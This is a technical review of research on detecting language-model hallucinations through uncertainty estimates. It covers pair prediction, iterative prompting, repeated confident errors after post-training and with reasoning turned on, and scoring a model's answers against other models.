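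For hallucination detection, however, this test is stricter than necessary. A model that answers "Elsa" 99% of the time has a gap of 1.29 bits, even though its answer is never false. The true distributions are also debatable because, as Tomov and colleagues acknowledge, nobody has shown that language models approach Wikipedia's frequencies with unlimited data. Their results show that entropy poorly measures how well a model knows a whole distribution of answers, but they don't show how many false answers a detector would miss.

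*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) examines answers labeled correct or incorrect and finds that ambiguity can make uncertainty scores too high or too low. When a question allows several valid outputs, correct answers get higher scores that overlap more with those of incorrect answers, which causes false alarms. When a question is underspecified, a model may arbitrarily pick one interpretation and stick to it, so its samples agree and their uncertainty scores are lower than those of incorrect answers.

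*Position* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) gives the example "When did the first Harry Potter movie come out?", which has different answers in different countries. A model that always assumes the same country will return the same date every time, even if the user lives elsewhere. The paper cites an estimate that ambiguities of this kind affect 56% of the test questions in Natural Questions, a widely used collection of Google queries. If that is right, ambiguity also affects benchmarks that were not designed to study it.

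Some researchers therefore measure ambiguity separately. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) reports that uncertainty scores predict errors better when combined with a signal of the question's ambiguity. The method was tested only in English, and its models need training questions labeled for ambiguity, which many fields lack.

*From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) estimates a question's ambiguity from its possible interpretations, before the model answers it. "Who won the championship in 2024?" could refer to many sports, and a system can detect that without knowing any of the winners. The estimate therefore depends little on what the model doesn't know, and it takes less computation than repeatedly sampling answers. But the method suits questions that a clarification would settle, and the question about the fire triangle has three right answers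 however clearly a user words it.

### Whether the two kinds are well defined

Several recent papers question whether researchers could separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty even with perfect measurements. Kirchhof and colleagues imagine a learner that has ruled out every possibility for a coin except that it always lands heads or always lands tails. If epistemic uncertainty means disagreement among plausible models, it is at its maximum of 1 bit, because the two remaining models predict opposite results. But if it means the number of models that still fit the data, it is close to its minimum, because only two are left. A third definition, based on distance from the training data, gives no fixed answer for this coin.

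Whether uncertainty counts as aleatoric or epistemic can also depend on what an observer could find out. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that a fair coin toss is usually considered aleatoric, but someone who knew the coin's exact physical state could predict the result better than chance. The toss would then involve epistemic uncertainty. So the distinction is clear only within a chosen model of the situation. Similarly, a chatbot's uncertainty about a vague question looks irreducible until it asks the user to clarify.

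*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) challenges the common definition of epistemic uncertainty as the uncertainty that more data could remove. It describes a case with 1 bit of uncertainty, all of it in the disagreement term. More data from the usual source never reduces this uncertainty, but a single observation from a different source removes it completely. For example, a language model won't learn a person's birthday from a million more news articles that never mention it, but would learn it from one birth certificate. Whether uncertainty is reducible therefore depends on which data someone can collect.

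Estimates of the two kinds of uncertainty are also hard to separate in practice. Kirchhof and colleagues cite tests of deep ensembles and other methods in which the two estimates had rank correlations of 0.8 to 0.999. This is consistent with Abe and colleagues' finding that disagreement between image classifiers in an ensemble closely follows the classifiers' own uncertainty.

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) calls the traditional view contradictory and proposes starting from the decision someone has to make. Kirchhof and colleagues would keep the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" as long as researchers define them and state what they are for. An error detector has to decide whether to trust an answer, so the terminology matters less than whether the spread comes from several right answers or from guesses. Two methods try to determine this with a single model by checking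 whether giving the model one answer changes its prediction of the next.

### Predicting answers in pairs

A bag contains equal numbers of two-headed and two-tailed coins. Someone draws a coin without looking at it and tosses it twice. The first toss is 50/50, as with a fair coin, but the second always matches the first.

| Result of two tosses | Fair coin | Coin from the bag |
|---|---|---|
| Two heads | 25% | 50% |
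| One head and one tail | 50% | 0% |
| Two tails | 25% | 50% |

The first toss of a fair coin provides no information about the second, but the first toss of a coin from the bag provides 1 bit, enough to determine the second. An ensemble with one member certain of heads and the other certain of tails also has 1 bit of disagreement. In the four-member conflict, one answer from a randomly chosen member provides 0.86 bits about that member's next answer, close to the 0.92 bits of disagreement. A single model that correctly predicts pairs of answers can therefore provide much of the information that would otherwise require an ensemble.

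Johnson and colleagues train such a model as follows:

1. Collect two independent answers to each training question from the source that the model should imitate, such as two human experts.
2. Train the model to predict one answer from the question, and the other from the question plus the answer already given.
3. For a new question, have the model propose an answer y, and record its probability, p₁.
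4. Show the model y as if an expert had given it, and record the probability, p₂, that another expert would also answer y.

They compare this to a student who peeks at someone else's answer. Peeking doesn't help a student who already knows how experts respond, so p₂ stays equal to p₁. If p₂ is higher, the model was missing something. Their estimate of the error in p₁ is

V = p₁(p₂ − p₁)

To see why this works, let q be the true probability of y for a particular input. Among inputs that a calibrated model treats alike, p₁ is the average of q. The product p₁p₂ is the probability that both experts answer y, which is the average of q². So V is the average of q² minus the square of the average of q, which is the variance of q around the model's prediction.

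For heads on a fair coin, p₁ and p₂ are both 0.5, so V is 0. For a coin from the bag, p₁ is 0.5 but p₂ is 1, so V is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. This is correct because the true probability is either 0 or 1, and the squared distance from 0.5 to either is 0.25.

The ratio p₁/p₂ is a confidence score, which is 1 for the fair coin and 0.5 for the coin from the bag. Johnson and colleagues prove that if a calibrated model gives only answers with a score of at least 0.95, no more than 5% of them will be ones the experts would never give. The guarantee concerns what experts would say, so it doesn't cover misconceptions the experts share.

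For their image test, Johnson and colleagues used CIFAR-10H, in which more than 50 people labeled each picture. The task was to predict what share of people would choose each label. A harder version scrambled the central pixels of each image and added extra classes. The table compares each method's own estimate of its squared error with the actual error.

| Method | Estimated error | Actual error | Estimated error, harder version | Actual error, harder version |
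|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of eight networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Pair prediction, ordinary network | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.134 | 0.154 |
| Pair prediction, network designed for better uncertainty estimates | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

The ensemble's actual error nearly tripled in the harder version, but its estimate of that error didn't change. The eight networks probably had the same difficulty with the scrambled images and so made similar predictions. Pair prediction doesn't depend on the networks failing in different ways, and its estimates rose with the error.

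Johnson and colleagues trained a small language model with 19 million parameters to make statements about the digits of π. For the digit 6, correct statements included "That's an even number" and "It is spelled S I X", so wording and content varied even when the model had learned the digit. Early digits appeared more often in training than later ones, so the model learned some and had to guess others.

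When asked about digit 2,506, which it had not learned, the model gave "Sure, that's six" a probability of about 0.8%. When that sentence was supplied as an expert's answer, the probability of the model repeating it rose to about 3.2%, so the confidence score was only 0.25. Johnson and colleagues sampled 120 statements for each of the first 3,000 digits. The share of false statements was usually within the proven limit, and filtering by the score removed false statements at least as well as filtering by probability or by clusters of equivalent answers. A few scores were above 1, which is impossible for a calibrated model, and some malformed answers had scores of 10,000 or more.

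These tests support the method in principle, but the systems tested were very different from a current assistant. The method needs pairs of independent answers to the same question, which ordinary web text rarely provides. Johnson and colleagues suggest collecting such pairs for fine-tuning, the additional training of an existing model. They expect the method to scale, though they had not tried it on a large language model. Calibration is also harder for pairs of long texts than for pairs of image labels, as the impossible scores show.

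### Feeding earlier answers back into the prompt

*To Believe or Not to Believe Your LLM* (Abbasi Yadkori et al., 2024) applies a similar idea to existing models without training them on paired answers. Hamidieh and colleagues describe the method, iterative prompting, as adding a model's earlier answers to later prompts and checking whether the resulting probabilities are consistent.

In the Judi Dench question, the model gives each of three counties a probability of one third. If the prompt mentions Lancashire as an earlier answer, a guessing model might raise Lancashire to 80% and lower the other two to 10% each. If mentioning either of the other counties raises its probability by the same amount, the earlier answer provides 0.66 bits of information about the next one. A model that knows the fire triangle should keep heat, fuel and oxygen at one third each after seeing "heat", so the earlier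 answer provides no information about the next one.

However, an existing model has not learned to treat the added answer as an independent expert's opinion. It might copy the answer because it appears in the prompt, even if its stored knowledge supports a different one. It might also exclude "heat" because it has already been given, and choose between fuel and oxygen. Seeing an earlier answer would then provide 0.58 bits about the next one, almost as much as in the guessing case, even though the model has stored all three components. Tomov and colleagues object that the method relies on unrealistic assumptions about how language models respond to misleading context, and cite research on conflicts between a prompt and a model's stored knowledge.

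In Tomov and colleagues' experiments, iterative prompting never beat semantic entropy on TriviaQA, and on MAQA\* it scored at most 0.60, compared with 0.59 for semantic entropy. Hamidieh and colleagues report that the original paper found improvements mainly on questions with several right answers, the same kind of question on which Tomov and colleagues found scores near chance. Tomov and colleagues' result doesn't rule out that the method helps detect false answers, because they scored the gap from a whole distribution, but it weakens the claim that the method separates ignorance from ambiguity in general.

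Both methods work only if the model's answers vary. If a model gives a wrong answer a probability of 100%, seeing that answer again cannot raise the probability. In pair prediction, p₁ and p₂ are then both 1, so the estimated error is 0 and the confidence score is 1, just as for a fact the model knows. A calibrated model would almost never give a wrong answer a probability of 100%, so the protection against repeated errors comes from calibration.

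## How often a model repeats the same wrong answer

Sampling cannot expose errors that a model repeats across samples, so how well it works depends on what share of the model's errors are repeated. Some studies instead report a detector's score on a test set in which every error is repeated, but the share cannot be worked out from that score.

A simple formula connects the two, because AUROC is an average over wrong answers. If a share r of the errors repeat, and the right answers are the same throughout,

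AUROC = r × (AUROC on repeated errors) + (1 − r) × (AUROC on other errors)

In the test of semantic entropy on Llama 3.1 8B with science questions, Tan and colleagues measured 0.46 on repeated errors and 0.88 on the others. The formula then gives:

| Share of errors that repeat | AUROC over all errors |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.84 |
| 30% | 0.76 |
| 50% | 0.67 |
| 70% | 0.59 |

Semantic entropy would be a good detector for this model if 10% of the model's errors were repeated but a poor one if 70% were, even though it scores 0.46 on repeated errors in both cases.

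### Repeated errors in larger models

Tan and colleagues counted both kinds of error in nine post-trained models, five from the Qwen2.5 family (3 to 72 billion weights) and four from the Llama family (1 to 70 billion). The questions came from TriviaQA and SciQ, a set of science questions. They counted a wrong answer as repeated only if all fifteen samples, drawn at temperature 0.5, matched the greedy answer.

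Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of repeated errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Suppose a small model makes 300 errors, 60 of them repeated, and a larger one makes 150 errors, again with 60 repeated. The repeated share doubles from 20% to 40%. With the scores above, the AUROC of semantic entropy drops from 0.80 to 0.71, even though semantic entropy is no worse at detecting either kind of error and users of the larger model see half as many wrong answers.

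The count can stay stable even if different questions are answered wrongly. A larger model may correct some repeated errors but repeat one wrong answer to other questions, where the smaller model's answers varied. The low sampling temperature may also contribute, because a model that strongly prefers one answer will then give it in nearly every sample. If larger models have stronger preferences, more of their errors will pass the test.

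To compare detectors, Tan and colleagues built two test sets for each of four models with 7 to 14 billion weights. In one set all the errors were repeated, and the other had the same number of inconsistent errors. The table gives the range of AUROCs across the four models and two question sets.

| Detector | Repeated errors | Inconsistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, ten samples | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
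| Average token probability of one answer | 0.46–0.63 | 0.65–0.86 |
| P(True), without samples | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 |
| Probe on hidden states, trained on the other question set | 0.69–0.79 | 0.86–0.92 |
| Probe on hidden states, trained on the same question set | 0.75–0.86 | 0.86–0.96 |

The result for semantic entropy follows almost entirely from the definition. A repeated error has an entropy of 0, so it can at best tie with right answers. AUROC counts a tie as one half, which limits the score to 0.5. (Two of the eight scores are slightly higher, perhaps because the detector drew its own samples and a few of them differed.)

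The other results are more informative because those detectors don't compare samples. They also did worse on repeated errors, partly because of how those errors were selected. A model that gives the same answer sixteen times in a row usually assigns it a high probability, so selecting errors for consistency also selects errors that look correct by most measures of confidence. Probes generally had the highest scores on repeated errors, so hidden states contain some information about correctness that repeated sampling misses, but a probe needs answers labeled right or wrong to find it.

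### High agreement on hard questions

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) used a looser standard and harder questions. As a course assignment, 53 graduate computer science students drew 50 answers per question at temperature 1 from three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, for a total of 265,000 samples. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, and AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Agreement is the share of the 50 samples that give the most common answer.

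Ding treats 80% agreement as high, while Tan and colleagues require every sample to match. If a model gives one particular wrong answer 85% of the time, fifty samples will reach 80% agreement on it about 88% of the time, but fifteen samples will all match only about 9% of the time. The two studies could therefore report very different frequencies for the same behavior.

Across twelve combinations of model, prompt and question set, the rank correlation between agreement and the correctness of the most common answer ranged from 0.20 to 0.59. Ding calls this positive but weak. But a rank correlation with a right-or-wrong outcome can't reach 1, so these values make agreement look less predictive than it is. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed Ding's data in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* and reported AUROCs of 0.61 to 0.85 for agreement, which is within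 the usual range for hallucination detectors.

The table shows the GPQA results. Each entry is one student's 50 samples for one question, and the last two columns can be calculated from the others.

| Model | Most common answer right | Entries with at least 80% agreement | Wrong among those | Wrong among the rest | Share of all wrong entries with at least 80% agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
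| GPT-4.1 nano | 40% | 50% | 50% | 70% | 42% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 52% | 62% | 36% | 68% | 47% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, reasoning step by step | 58% | 59% | 28% | 62% | 39% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48% | 77% | 48% | 65% | 71% |

When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed, the answer was still wrong 48% of the time (95% confidence interval 40% to 56%). About 71% of its wrong entries had this much agreement, compared with about 47% for GPT-4.1 mini on the same questions. The larger model was more consistent but not more accurate. High agreement was also a weaker sign of correctness for GPT-4.1, whose error rate fell from 65% to 48% with high agreement, while mini's fell from 68% to 36%.

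Asking mini to reason step by step made high agreement more trustworthy. For the students who tried both prompts, the error rate among high-agreement entries fell from 39% to 28%, while the share of such entries stayed at 59%.

On 50 GPQA questions, agreement had a rank correlation of 0.31 with correctness, compared with 0.21 for the model's stated confidence and 0.19 for P(True), though these differences are well within the margin of error. Agreement was more useful for saving computation, since a rule that stopped sampling once a consensus had formed needed about 20 samples instead of 50 and made no more errors.

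These figures are limited evidence because the students wrote their own prompts and may have shared code. Nobody recorded the exact model versions, so some of the variation could come from changes to the models between runs. Ding therefore repeated the comparison in May 2026 with recorded versions, one fixed prompt, 48 GPQA questions and 20 samples per question. GPT-4.1 again gave more consistent answers than mini, with high agreement on 81% of questions compared with 63%. Both models were 48% accurate. The rank correlation was again lower for GPT-4.1 (0.35 compared with 0.41), but the sample is too small to confirm that difference.

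Some of the agreement came from an option's position rather than its content. Ding took 48 GPQA questions and drew 50 samples in each of three option orders, the original and two random ones. Shuffling reduced mini's accuracy from 50% to 29%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, and GPT-4.1's from 46% to 39%. Mini chose the same content in all three orders on 35% of questions, and GPT-4.1 on 56%. Both chose option D only about 15% of the time, whatever it contained. A bias toward a letter produces high agreement as long as the order stays fixed, even if the model has learned nothing about the subject. Free-form answers don't have this problem, so the GPQA figures may overstate how often a model would repeat an error in ordinary use.

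Mistakes in the answer key have a similar effect, because they make a reliably correct answer look like a repeated error. Ding suspects that a few GPQA questions are ambiguous or have the wrong key. On 28% of the questions, every student who ran GPT-4.1 got a confidently wrong result, but this figure includes any faulty questions, and on average only two or three students ran each one.

GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025 and does not reason before answering unless prompted to, so its 48% figure may not apply to the frontier models of late 2026. A small check of three newer Claude models also found that the largest was the most consistent but not the most accurate.

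### Confident errors before and after post-training

Ding suggests that post-training may concentrate a model's probability on one answer without making that answer more likely to be right. Semantic entropy scored lower after post-training in two of the three model families that Tomov and colleagues tested, which fits this explanation. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) examined the explanation directly by comparing five base models with their post-trained versions. The models came from the Mistral, Qwen and Llama families and had 7 to 14 billion weights.

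Each model answered 22,267 factual questions from TriviaQA and PopQA, a question set that includes many obscure subjects. Huang and colleagues generated one greedy answer per question and used the geometric mean of its token probabilities as the model's confidence. For example, an answer with three tokens whose probabilities are 0.99, 0.97 and 0.92 has a confidence of 0.96. They counted the wrong answers with a confidence of at least 0.95. The last two columns of the table, calculated from their counts, show how often answers that met this threshold were right.

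| Model | Confident errors, base | Confident errors, post-trained | Increase | Confident answers right, base | Confident answers right, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 97 | 1,366 | 14 times | 96% | 75% |
| Qwen3 8B | 50 | 1,768 | 35 times | 97% | 74% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38 | 596 | 16 times | 97% | 89% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 56 | 560 | 10 times | 97% | 89% |
| Qwen3 14B | 104 | 2,061 | 20 times | 96% | 77% |

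Confident errors became 10 to 35 times as common, partly because post-training also put many more right answers above the threshold. After post-training, 74% to 89% of confident answers were still right. Confident errors made up less than 1% of the base models' errors and 5% to 16% of the post-trained models'. Two annotators checked 500 of the confident errors and found 493 clearly false.

The exact size of the increase is uncertain because the paper's counts conflict. Its breakdown by question set lists 92 confident errors for Qwen3 8B before post-training and 924 after, a 10-fold increase, while the main results show a 35-fold increase. Mistral 7B's accuracy falls from 52% to 42% after post-training in the main results but rises from about 36% to 48% in the breakdown. Both sets of counts show at least a 10-fold increase in confident errors for every pair.

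Part of the increase comes from the chat format in which post-trained models normally receive questions. Huang and colleagues also tried plain questions without that format on Mistral 7B, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3 8B, the predecessor of Llama 3.1 8B:

| Model | Base | Post-trained, chat format | Post-trained, plain question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 |
| Llama 3 8B | 18 | 637 | 108 |
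| Qwen3 8B | 92 | 924 | 378 |

They attribute most of the overconfidence to the changed weights. Measured in errors, the changed weights alone account for about half of the increase in Mistral 7B, a third in Qwen3 8B and a seventh in Llama 3 8B. Still, when asked a plain question, every post-trained model made at least four times as many confident errors as its base model.

Confident errors increased at each stage of post-training in the Tülu 3 models, whose developers released a version from every stage. The base model, Llama 3.1 8B, made 63 confident errors. The count rose to 258 after training on example answers, 621 after training on human preferences and 852 after reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards. Answers averaged about three tokens at every stage, so a change in length doesn't explain the rise.

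Huang and colleagues trace part of this to the objective used in preference training. The model sees pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, and its loss on each pair is

−ln σ(βΔ)

where σ is the logistic function, which converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a positive constant. Δ measures how far training has raised the log-probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. The loss keeps falling as Δ grows, so training keeps widening the gap, even when the model has no information about which answer is true. When Huang and colleagues put a limit on the gap, Mistral 7B made 1,559 confident errors after eight passes through the preference data, compared with 2,409 under the standard objective.

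A model may not repeat a confident greedy answer when sampled, so the researchers also drew ten samples for each of 1,000 confident errors made by two of the post-trained models. The table shows how often the models repeated the same false answer.

| Temperature | Mistral 7B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 82.6% | 86.8% |
| 0.7 | 68.4% | 72.3% |
| 1.0 | 44.1% | 49.5% |

The paper's main text gives 68.4% as the figure for post-trained models in general, but in the detailed results it is the figure for Mistral 7B at temperature 0.7. The paper describes it in one place as a share of errors and in another as a share of generated answers, so it isn't directly comparable with the strict count by Tan and colleagues. Repetition also depends strongly on temperature, which makes it hard to give a single rate.

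If 68.4% of Mistral 7B's 1,366 confident errors repeat, these repeated errors make up about 7% of all its wrong answers. The total share of wrong answers that repeat would be higher, because a model can also repeat answers that contain lower-probability tokens.

Huang and colleagues also report that the AUROC of semantic entropy fell from 0.78 on base models to 0.51 on post-trained ones. The 0.51 probably describes only confident answers, so it doesn't establish that post-training makes sampling useless for all questions. The figures appear in a discussion of confident errors, and the closest detailed test used only answers with at least 0.95 confidence, 500 right and 500 wrong for each model. In that test, agreement among ten samples had an AUROC of 0.54 for Mistral 7B and 0.52 for Qwen3 8B. The 0.51 is also close to the scores that Tan and colleagues found on repeated errors, for much the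 same reason.

Even among these confident answers, a detector that used the model's probabilities did better than sampling. The entropy of the final layer's probabilities had an AUROC of 0.69 for Mistral 7B and 0.73 for Qwen3 8B. But the practical benefit was small. Withholding the 20% of confident answers with the highest entropy raised accuracy from 74.6% to 77.7% for Mistral and from 73.8% to 79.3% for Qwen.

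### The same model with reasoning on and off

Models that reason before answering usually also differ from other models in training data and size, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of reasoning. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, avoided this problem by using Qwen3, which can turn reasoning on or off without changing its weights. The study compared the two modes in the 8-billion- and 32-billion-parameter versions on 1,171 problems from five sets. Three sets contain mathematics problems with free-form answers, and the other two, GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro, are multiple-choice. The models answered each problem eight times at temperature 0.6, and two answers counted as agreeing if they matched exactly after a program had standardized their format.

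Althoubi measures how concentrated the wrong answers to a problem are by the chance that two of them, picked at random, are the same. If n samples are wrong and nₐ of them give the wrong answer a, this chance is

C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / [n(n − 1)]

where the sum runs over the different wrong answers. Suppose six of eight samples are wrong. If they split 4, 1 and 1 among three answers, then C = (4 × 3 + 0 + 0)/(6 × 5) = 0.4. If they split 2, 2 and 2, then C = (2 + 2 + 2)/30 = 0.2. Althoubi calls C the collision index. It leaves out right answers, so unlike overall agreement it doesn't rise merely because a model gets more samples right.

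The table shows the results for the 8-billion-parameter version. C is averaged over problems that had at least two wrong samples. A problem counts as mostly wrong if at most three of its eight samples were right.

| Problem set | C, reasoning off | C, reasoning on | Mostly wrong, reasoning off | Mostly wrong, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 11% | 3% |
| AIME | 0.14 | 0.26 | 80% | 17% |
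| AMC | 0.22 | 0.25 | 31% | 6% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.65 | 0.77 | 47% | 34% |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.60 | 0.75 | 21% | 15% |

Wrong answers were more concentrated with reasoning on, and the 32-billion-parameter version showed the same pattern on all five sets. If reasoning had no effect, ten results in the same direction would occur by chance about once in a thousand. The evidence is somewhat weaker than that, because the ten comparisons involve only two sets of weights. Four of the comparisons are also individually compatible with no difference.

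With reasoning on, the model fails mainly on harder problems, which may have a particularly tempting wrong answer. To check whether this explained the higher C, Althoubi repeated the comparison using only problems on which both modes had at least two wrong samples. Nine of the ten comparisons had enough such problems, and C was higher with reasoning on in all nine. The typical increase was 0.12, compared with 0.13 before this restriction. A bias toward certain option letters doesn't easily explain the increase either, because the weights and the order of the options were the same in both modes.

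Althoubi also reports that reasoning reduced the number of distinct answers, for example from 522 to 339 on MATH-500 with the 8-billion-parameter version. This is weaker evidence, because a model that makes fewer errors also has fewer chances to produce new wrong answers.

Majority voting should work less well when a model repeats the same wrong answer more often, but only on some problems. With eight samples, the right answer always wins if five or more are right, and it cannot win if none are. How the wrong answers split matters mainly when one to three samples are right. With three right and five wrong, for example, the right answer wins if the wrong ones split 2, 2 and 1, and loses if all five are the same.

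Reasoning greatly reduces the number of problems on which this can happen. Averaged over both versions and all five sets, the share of mostly wrong problems fell from 37% to 14%. On problems with one to three right samples, voting seemed to recover the right answer less often with reasoning on. The rate was 6.7% with reasoning and 13.0% without it for the 8-billion version, and 14.9% with reasoning and 20.1% without it for the 32-billion version, but there were too few such problems to be sure of the difference.

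These two effects roughly cancel. Althoubi compared four reasoning models with four others, counting each Qwen3 version once in each mode. On MATH-500, voting over eight samples instead of taking one raised accuracy by 1.1 percentage points for the reasoning models and 3.5 points for the others. But the reasoning models had fewer errors to correct, and voting eliminated about 25% of errors in both groups. On the other four problem sets, it eliminated 16% of errors for the reasoning models and 9% for the others.

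Althoubi tried seven ways of weighting votes by a measure of confidence, on eight models and five problem sets, and none of the 280 combinations was significantly better than an unweighted vote. The weighted and unweighted votes gave the same answer in 98.5% of cases.

For error detection, reasoning had a small cost. The table gives the AUROC of agreement among the eight samples.

| | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
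|---|---|---|
| 8 billion weights, MATH-500 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| 8 billion weights, other four sets | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| 32 billion weights, MATH-500 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| 32 billion weights, other four sets | 0.89 | 0.83 |

These scores cover every error the model made, so they are all much higher than those on test sets made up of repeated errors. Agreement did better with reasoning off on only three of the five sets. A user who turns reasoning on gets fewer wrong answers, but agreement is somewhat less likely to reveal the ones that remain.

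### How much a fixed preference explains

Zhang and colleagues asked whether a fixed preference on each question is enough to explain agreement on wrong answers. If a model chooses the wrong option B 85% of the time on one question, about 85% of independent draws will be B in every run, so the preference alone explains the agreement.

To test this on Ding's data, they took each student's run on a question and used the other students' runs on that question to estimate how often the model gives each answer. They then drew independent samples from these estimates and compared the agreement in simulated wrong runs with that in real ones. The simulation, which assumes a fixed preference among answers, reproduced 81% to 93% of the observed agreement on GPQA and 59% to 78% on AIME.

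They repeated the test on five open-weight models: Qwen3.5 (9 and 122 billion weights), Qwen3.8 (27 billion) and Gemma 4 (26 and 31 billion). They ran each question four times with the same procedure, drawing 32 samples per run at temperature 0.7. Here a fixed preference reproduced essentially all the agreement for every model and both question sets.

The difference could come from the models or from how the data were collected. The study can't separate the two, but data collection seems the more likely cause. When a program repeatedly samples the same model with the same prompt, the draws are independent, so a fixed preference should account for all the agreement. But the students wrote different prompts, which may have led the model to favor different wrong answers in different runs. Zhang and colleagues found that allowing preferences to vary between runs more than accounted for the unexplained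 agreement on AIME.

Calling a repeated error a fixed preference doesn't explain its cause, which could be a misconception in the training text or a bias toward one option.

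## Whether other models catch the repeated errors

If a model repeats an error in every sample, other models can expose it only if they don't make the same error. Researchers have tested this by using other models' answers to detect errors and by counting how often different models make the same mistakes.

### Scoring a model against its peers

Hamidieh and colleagues avoid training an ensemble by using models that already exist. Their main experiments used five post-trained models with 7 to 9 billion weights, from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen, Gemma and Granite families. One of them is the reference model, whose answers the user wants to check. Each model answers the question more than once at temperature 0.7. A separate language model then converts every answer into a list of numbers so a program can compare their meanings. Two answers that mean nearly the same thing have a similarity close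 to 1.

Let W be the average similarity within the reference model's own answers, and let B be the average similarity between its answers and those of the other models. The method computes three scores:

spread = 1 − W

gap = W − B

total = spread + gap = 1 − B

Hamidieh and colleagues use the gap as their measure of epistemic uncertainty. W cancels out of the sum, so the total is how much the reference model's answers differ from the other models' answers.

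The table works through five cases, in which two answers have a similarity of 1 if they mean the same and 0 otherwise.

| Case | W | B | Spread | Gap | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every model always gives the one right answer | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The reference model repeats an error, and the others answer differently | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Every model guesses evenly among the same ten answers | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
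| Every model repeats the same error | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Each model always gives a different right answer | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

When only the reference model repeats an error, the spread doesn't flag it, but the gap is at its maximum. When every model guesses, the gap is 0 even though at least nine guesses in ten are wrong, so the gap can't replace the spread. An error that every model repeats gets the same scores as a correct answer that every model repeats. If each model consistently gives a different correct answer, the gap and the total both falsely indicate an error.

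To see whether the gap helps where sampling fails, Hamidieh and colleagues pooled answers from ten datasets and divided them into thirds by spread. In the third with the least spread, wrong answers had larger gaps than right ones. The difference shrank as the spread grew. The gap was also larger for wrong answers among the 5% of answers with the least spread. Some earlier methods consult another model only if the reference model's samples disagree to some degree, so they leave unanimous errors unchecked.

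### The test with an equal number of answers

Five models could do better than one merely because they produce more answers. Hamidieh and colleagues therefore compared two answers from each of the five models with ten answers from the reference model. The table shows AUROCs averaged over the five models, each taking a turn as the reference. (The translation row averages the results for individual models, because the paper's own averages for that task conflict with them.)

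| Task | Spread, ten answers from one model | Gap alone | Total, two answers from each of five models |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, questions that combine several facts | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| CoQA, questions in a conversation about a text | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| WMT16, German to English translation | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| XSum, news summaries | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| NQ-open, Google searches | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.73 |
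| TriviaQA | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| AmbigQA, partly ambiguous questions | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| GSM8K, grade-school math | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| QASPER, questions about scientific papers | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| TruthfulQA, popular misconceptions | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.56 |

The total did better than the spread on every task. The largest improvement, 0.15 on HotpotQA, is also among the most reliable, because all five models improved and each had made 29 to 42 errors. The improvements on CoQA and translation are much less certain. Each dataset contributed only 100 questions, and the models answered 91% to 97% correctly on these two tasks, so each AUROC depends on three to nine wrong answers. With five wrong answers in 100, an AUROC of 0.80 has a standard error of about 0.12.

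Hamidieh and colleagues also tested two larger commercial models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. So the method can also help larger models, although 0.58 is still close to guessing.

Drawing more answers from one model did not match using several models. On TriviaQA, increasing the samples from five to twenty raised the average AUROC of the spread from 0.74 to 0.77, while one answer from each of the five models gave 0.89. The exact size of the advantage is unclear. When both methods used ten answers, it was 0.12 in this test but only 0.04 in the main results, which used the same models and question set.

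The benefit to a user is smaller than the AUROCs might suggest. On HotpotQA, the models were right 63% of the time. Withholding the 20% of answers with the highest spread raised this to 66.2%, and withholding the 20% with the highest total raised it to 69.2%. The corresponding figures on TriviaQA were 69.0% and 70.2%. On TruthfulQA, the total did slightly worse, reaching 73.0% compared with 75.0% for the spread. Loading five models also takes time. On a single graphics processor, the five-model version took 392 seconds and the one-model version took 244, although both produced ten answers.

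### When the models are right about different things

The gap alone did worse than the spread on seven of the ten tasks. One reason is that the gap is, by definition, close to 0 when every model guesses. Another, according to Hamidieh and colleagues, is that some tasks have many right answers. For example, two good summaries of a news story may choose different facts, which raises the gap even though neither summary is wrong.

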